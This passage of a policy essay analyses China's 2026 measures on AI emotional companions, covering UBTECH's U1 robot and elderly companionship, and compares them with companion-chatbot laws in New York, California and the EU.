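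The robot's launch came close to when the measures took effect, but they did not cause it. UBTECH had been taking deposits since 2 June, and a robot with 88 moving joints takes far longer to develop than the few weeks between the final text and the first orders. The measures may have influenced how the company describes the robot. UBTECH told Southern Metropolis Daily that it treats them as its minimum standard and offers adults "companionship" but not an intimate relationship. The measures forbid virtual partners only for minors, so they do not require that distinction for adults.

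UBTECH also announced an ethics committee at the launch. 顾 (2026), in *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”，连“仿生”都差点意思*, says the committee was set up hastily and links it to public criticism since deposits opened. On 4 July the China Humanoid Robot 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation issued their joint appeal on companion humanoids, which also asked companies to strengthen privacy protection. The appeal is voluntary and carries no penalty.

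#### How the measures apply to hardware

The measures regulate the service inside a robot and largely leave the machine to other rules. UBTECH says the U1 recognises emotions, remembers past conversations and starts new ones unprompted, so its conversation almost certainly counts as sustained emotional interaction. The provider would then have the same general duties as an app provider. The measures also allow the two-hour reminder to be spoken, since a pop-up makes little sense on a robot without a screen. A robotics worker quoted by Zhejiang Daily put the U1's battery life at two to four hours, so some users might hear the reminder only once before the robot needed charging.

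Registration is more awkward because a phone app usually has one user, whereas a home robot may talk to the woman who bought it, her father with dementia and her visiting nine-year-old grandson. UBTECH sells only to adults, but minors can still talk to the robot after it is sold. The measures do not specify how a provider should tell household members apart, and using face or voice recognition would mean collecting more sensitive data.

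The law professor Zhang Li proposes safeguards for this setting in the Legal Daily (法治日报). He says a robot should keep its cameras and microphones off unless needed, show clearly when they are on and process data on the device where possible. He also wants robots to have a physical emergency stop and companies to give notice before ending a service. Doubao gave its users 12 days' notice. If a U1's service ended, its owner would also be left with an expensive body that could no longer hold the same conversation.

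### Elderly companionship or withdrawal

Several commentators expected the measures to push companies towards older users. Zhu Keli, an economist at a private research institute, predicted in Beijing News' *告别“赛博恋人”？新规为AI情感陪伴戴紧箍，豆包、千问切割* (2026) that the measures would steer companies away from emotional dependence and towards elderly care and similar uses. Tian told Southern Metropolis Daily that companionship for older people would become a licensed business with higher prices. The measures do not create such a licence, so licensing would require new rules.

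The companies' behaviour so far gives these forecasts little support. ByteDance moved its customised characters to another app, while Alibaba and Tencent withdrew theirs from their main chatbots. Xingye and Zhumengdao kept offering adults role-play. Companies that run such apps have a good reason to continue, because the apps can bring in substantial revenue. Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, earned US$18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, over a third of their parent company's revenue, according to the prospectus that Beijing Daily cites. Much of the income comes from small extras such as a character's secret diary. Someone like Mr Chen, the invented 78-year-old user of Evening Tea, may well not pay for one.

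UBTECH is the main company here that names older people as customers. It lists elderly companionship among the U1's commercial uses, and a demonstration at the launch showed two robots chatting with an older person on a sofa. But it named this market before the measures took effect, and it also targets single people. 顾 asks why a robot for older people needs to look like a romantic hero, as the male model wears a black suit and gold-rimmed glasses. Neither model can cook, clean or help someone out of a chair.

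Five months is a short time to develop a new product, so a shift could still come. The CAC is well placed to detect one, because providers must examine their users' ages in the security assessments they submit. If it published the totals each year, outsiders could see whether the number of older users was growing and which companies they chose.

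## Do restriction and promotion support each other?

Restriction and promotion are compatible in law, mainly because the measures place only mild restrictions on services for adults. It is still unclear whether they help each other in practice. The rules may steer investment towards useful products, as one legal scholar expects. Restriction and promotion may also conflict, since a lonely person is likely to become attached to a good companion. Or the rules may be vague enough to let officials tighten or relax control as politics and the economy require. More than one of these could be true.

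### Steering investment

The law professor Chen Liang is the most optimistic. He told 郭 that the measures push companies to stop chasing total immersion and user "stickiness" and to look for healthy forms of interaction with clear limits, and that resources should then flow to products with real social value.

Restriction can support promotion only if the rules burden engagement-driven products more than useful ones. The paperwork doesn't do this, because Evening Tea, the hypothetical companion app for older people, needs the same security assessment at launch as a virtual-girlfriend app. The ban on making dependence a goal could, because it threatens companies that earn more the longer people stay. In the Legal Daily (法治日报), 崔 describes businesses that rely on user stickiness and paid extras and use the emotional bond to make a profit.

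The effect therefore depends heavily on who pays. Suppose a district of Hangzhou pays Evening Tea 10 yuan a month for each resident. Every extra hour of chat then adds to the company's computing costs but not its revenue, so it has no reason to keep 78-year-old Mr Chen up until midnight. If Mr Chen instead pays 2 yuan each time the companion sings him an aria, the company has much the same incentives as a romance app, even though the rules promote elderly companionship.

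Public money could influence developers more than Article 6 does. 辛 cites an estimate that consumers worldwide had spent US$221 million on 337 companion apps by July 2025. China paid out more than that in care vouchers, about US$250 million, between January and early March 2026. The vouchers probably don't cover AI companions now. If the government let people spend them on AI companions sold for a flat fee, many developers would have a strong reason to change their business model.

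Growth in elderly companionship alone would not prove Chen Liang right, because the population is ageing and the eldercare robot pilot began a year before the measures took effect. AI wheelchairs are a useful comparison because they serve the same customers but are not covered by the measures. If investment in companions for older people grew much faster than investment in AI wheelchairs after July 2026, that would support his view, although the State Council's "AI Plus" policy might explain part of the difference. A move from paid extras to flat fees would be stronger evidence.

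His prediction would be weakened if romance apps kept their market share, or if companies relabelled old products as elderly companionship. So far the large technology companies have mostly withdrawn customised characters or moved them to other apps, which is not the redirection he predicted, but five months is too short to rule it out.

### Attachment and dependence

Mr Chen likes Evening Tea and comes back every evening because it remembers his late wife's favourite opera, asks about his knee without prompting and is always available to talk. The state encourages the company to sell to people like him, but the rules forbid it from aiming to make them dependent.

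The measures avoid a direct contradiction because they forbid harmful pandering and making dependence a goal, but not attachment itself. A company may still offer comfort that a user comes to value. 崔 argues that an emotional bond does not by itself justify heavy restrictions on a service.

陈姿含 (Chen Zihan), a law professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, takes a similar view in the Legal Daily (法治日报). 陈姿含 writes that the state should intervene to protect people's capacity to decide for themselves, but should not try to eliminate the emotional satisfaction they get from AI.

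This argument is part of a broader account of how Chinese regulation has changed. According to 陈姿含, China first regulated the elements of AI, such as data, algorithms and networks, then content, and with the measures it has begun to regulate relationships. Fang, Dong and Yuan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, likewise call the measures a "relationship-safety framework" in *AI Companionship Without Manipulation*.

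Regulating relationships with AI brings the law into private conversations. 陈姿含 justifies this by distinguishing voluntary choices from autonomous ones. A person may willingly use an AI companion after it has weakened their ability to do without it. That reasoning alone could justify almost any interference in an adult's life, so 陈姿含 warns against "well-meaning overreach" and approves of the measures' reliance on reminders, user controls and an easy exit for adults. On this reading, the gentler treatment of adults is a form of graded supervision.

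That is a fair description of the rules, and it explains why the conflict has stayed mild. If Mr Chen becomes over-dependent, Evening Tea must remind him prominently that he is talking to AI. It does not have to limit his hours or forget his wife's favourite opera. The company can comply while he remains as attached as before, so the two policies are compatible, but the protection is fairly weak. Stricter limits on memory or unprompted messages might protect dependent users better, but they would make the product much worse company.

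The conflict would also be more serious if older people were especially prone to dependence. 崔 groups them with minors as a high-risk population, arguing that both are less able to recognise emotions and protect themselves. This is too sweeping, because older people differ widely in these abilities, and researchers have hardly compared age groups. Loneliness seems a better criterion. 辛 told Legal Affairs Reference that people who are already lonely or anxious are more likely to become deeply immersed. Elderly companionship is aimed at lonely people, so those who use it most may also be those most at risk.

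An experiment could show how far the two policies conflict. A provider could randomly assign older volunteers to a companion that sends unprompted messages or one that doesn't, and follow them for six months. If people without the messages were less dependent but felt no lonelier, companies could satisfy both policies by leaving the messages out. If they were less dependent but lonelier, the policies would conflict, at least for that feature. The provider could then repeat the test for long-term memory.

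If regulators ordered the provider of an AI companion for older people to remove its memory because users had become dependent, the restrictions would clearly limit a use that the rules promote. If older people's use of AI companions grew for several years with no fall in their contact with other people, that would suggest the conflict is manageable.

### Official discretion

A less flattering interpretation is that vague rules suit the officials who apply them. Officials can cite Article 6 when they want growth and Article 8 after a scandal, without amending the rules. Companies that cannot tell whether they are complying also have good reason to stay on friendly terms with their regulator. The measures do not define "sustained" interaction, "excessive" pandering or a "major" financial loss, and Article 22 lets regulators add new reasons for a security assessment. Geopolitechs expected companies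 to find it extremely difficult to turn the draft into concrete compliance steps.

A more innocent explanation is the division of labour that Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, an analysis of the draft for the Carnegie Endowment. The CAC writes general duties, and standards bodies with more technical expertise supply the definitions and tests. Done well, this makes the rules easier to update, but poor execution produces vague regulations and overly prescriptive compliance demands.

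The timing of supporting documents has varied. China's rules on labelling AI content and the standard that explains them both took effect on 1 September 2025. For generative AI, a document on testing came several months after the rules. The national standards committee, TC260, had called for submissions for a companion standard by February 2026, but the legal researcher 马 still found no integrated standard in November.

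Singer and Sheehan also describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260. A dialogue would count as "emotional interaction" if it met two of three conditions: the AI actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it uses a "structured empathetic style". This test is far more precise than the measures, but it would be easy to avoid. A company that switched off emotion recognition would meet at most the third condition, so its app would fall outside the rules and might also no longer detect when users were in distress. The test would also need to measure duration, because the final text covers only sustained interaction.

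Several of the provisions that Singer and Sheehan discuss changed before the measures were final:

- **Scope.** They asked whether the rules would cover virtually all chatbots, and the final text narrowed the scope.
- **Training data.** The draft required separate consent before a company trained models on users' interaction data. They called this a "prime candidate" for softening, because almost all companies use such data. The final text requires separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information.
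- **Suicide.** They cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger's sudden arrival in a private chat could make matters worse. The final text drops the required human takeover.
- **Imitated relatives.** The final text drops the ban for older users.

All four changes help companies and fit Singer and Sheehan's observation that China has spent three years streamlining AI compliance to protect its competitiveness. But the five bodies also added fines, banned virtual partners for minors and extended the duty to provide an easy exit, so concern for the economy explains only part of the revision. Officials probably relaxed the duties that were most expensive or hardest to carry out, and tightened the rules where public concern was greatest, especially for children.

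The discretion theory can explain almost any outcome, since both strict and lenient enforcement fit it. Comparing similar breaches would test it better. Suppose inspectors find that a companion for older people and a romance app both make users feel guilty for leaving. If the first company gets a quiet telephone call and app stores remove the second app, the encouragement of elderly companionship is probably protecting the first company informally. Different penalties for the same breach before and after a change in economic policy would also support the theory.

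Published risk grades and penalties that consistently followed them would count against it. Outsiders cannot yet compare penalties with grades, because regulators do not appear to have published any penalties under the measures. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told 郭 that regulators should keep improving the rules as new risks appear. That could mean updating the rules carefully or changing them whenever it suits regulators, depending on whether regulators explain their decisions.

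### Laws in New York, California and the EU

China is unusual in restricting companions and promoting particular uses of them in the same text. None of the main American and European laws on the subject does this:

| Law | Status | Limits on emotional design | Companion uses promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | No inducing dependence; no virtual relatives or partners for minors | Culture, childcare, elderly companionship, special needs |
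| New York's first companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | None beyond reminders that the user is talking to AI | None |
| New York's law on unsafe features | Signed 28 October 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | No flattery, claimed emotions or claimed relationships, unless the company has checked that the user is an adult | None |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Mainly limits on sexual content and break reminders for minors | None |
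| California's law on child safety | Signed September 2026 | Companies must assess and reduce risks to children | None |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban in force since February 2025; disclosure duty due from 2 August 2026 | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | None |

New York's first law deals mainly with emergencies. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law, 2025) requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. According to 辛, companions must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 imposes a similar duty regarding suicide and, from July 2027, will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

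The 2026 laws go much further for children. In California, chatbot developers must now examine how their products could harm children and explain what they have done to remove the dangers, and they must also undergo an outside audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). New York's new law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including flattery, claims to have human emotions, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and the use of personal matters the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

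Evening Tea has many of the features on this list. If Mr Chen lived in Brooklyn, the app could not ask about yesterday's visit to the dentist until the company had checked that he was an adult. Until the state's attorney general issues rules on age checks, his own statement that he was 78 would not be enough. The company would have to offer more than one method, including one that either did not require government identification or let him stay anonymous. After the check, the new law would not limit how much the app could flatter him.

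New York thus avoids most of the conflict by separating children from adults. It treats the features that create a bond as unsafe for children, and lets adults decide for themselves. The law exempts products such as customer service bots that cannot discuss other topics, but gives companions for the elderly no special treatment. The state promotes those companions outside the statute, through a programme its Office for the Aging began in 2022 to give older residents ElliQ, a talking companion robot. New York therefore also combines restriction and promotion, but through separate bodies and for different age groups.

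The EU's AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or hardship, to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Duball reported in July, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, that companion and chatbot providers would have to disclose from 2 August 2026 that their products are not human.

The European ban covers vulnerability due to age in general, whereas Article 8 of the measures singles out only minors. However, a widow who gradually gave up her choir for a chatbot might struggle to show significant harm under the ban. The Act supports innovation through sandboxes open to all kinds of AI systems, without singling out companionship.

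### American procedure and Chinese values

辛 compares China's draft with the 2025 laws of New York and California. She calls the American approach, which leaves most choices to users, a procedural defence based on individual rational choice. She calls the Chinese approach active regulation based on social relations and values, because it treats users as people with families and communities.

The contrast describes the 2025 American laws well, but it fits their history less well. California's bill originally required companies to prevent chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can encourage compulsive use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention, and legislators removed the clause. They also removed a requirement for outside audits after business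 groups opposed it. Some California legislators had therefore wanted to regulate design but did not prevail. 辛 also points to court rulings that treat computer code and platforms' editorial choices as protected speech. Lobbying and constitutional law seem to have shaped the American laws at least as much as a belief that AI is a neutral tool.

The 2026 laws weaken the contrast further. New York will ban any flattery of minors, whereas China bans only excessive pandering that has harmful effects. New York will also prohibit chatbots from implying that they have a personal relationship with a 16-year-old, while China still allows a 16-year-old to have an AI hiking companion. According to the New York State Senate's announcement, the bill targets the ways chatbots can stimulate emotional connections with minors. California has also brought back independent audits, which its legislators had dropped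 a year earlier. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that states are moving beyond disclosure and crisis protocols to regulate how chatbots are designed.

The contrast is more accurate for adults. New York lifts its design limits after an age check, while China's bans on manipulation and inducing dependence protect users of every age. But the two have moved closer. 辛 had counted the ban on imitating older users' relatives among China's special protections, but the final text leaves that choice to the user.

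The clearest remaining difference is over what companions are for. New York's ban on flattery also reflects values, since it rests on a view of what is good for children. But New York does not tell companies which relationships to build, or require training data to conform to an official list of virtues. China does require training data to conform to such a list, and Article 6 names the uses the state considers worthwhile. 辛's description of Chinese regulation as value-based is accurate in this respect, partly because the regulation promotes those uses.

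Enforcement also differs. Singer and Sheehan contrast American reliance on liability and lawsuits with China's central oversight. SB 243 fits this description because injured users can claim their actual losses or US$1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. New York fits it less well because the attorney general enforces both laws. Under the new one, the penalty can reach US$25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

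The attorney general still has to persuade a judge, while the CAC can itself order a company to suspend a service. This difference matters most where the wording is vague, as it can be in both China and New York. Gluck warns that parts of New York's law leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". American courts will probably settle the meaning of "flattery" in published judgments. In China, standards committees and private meetings between officials and companies may do more to define "excessive" pandering.

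Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harms to individuals, and detailed technical rules for larger threats. Emotional dependence is a continuing harm to an individual, so their argument would favour lawsuits. But a widow deeply attached to her AI companion is unlikely to sue the company that provides it, and may fear losing it if she does.
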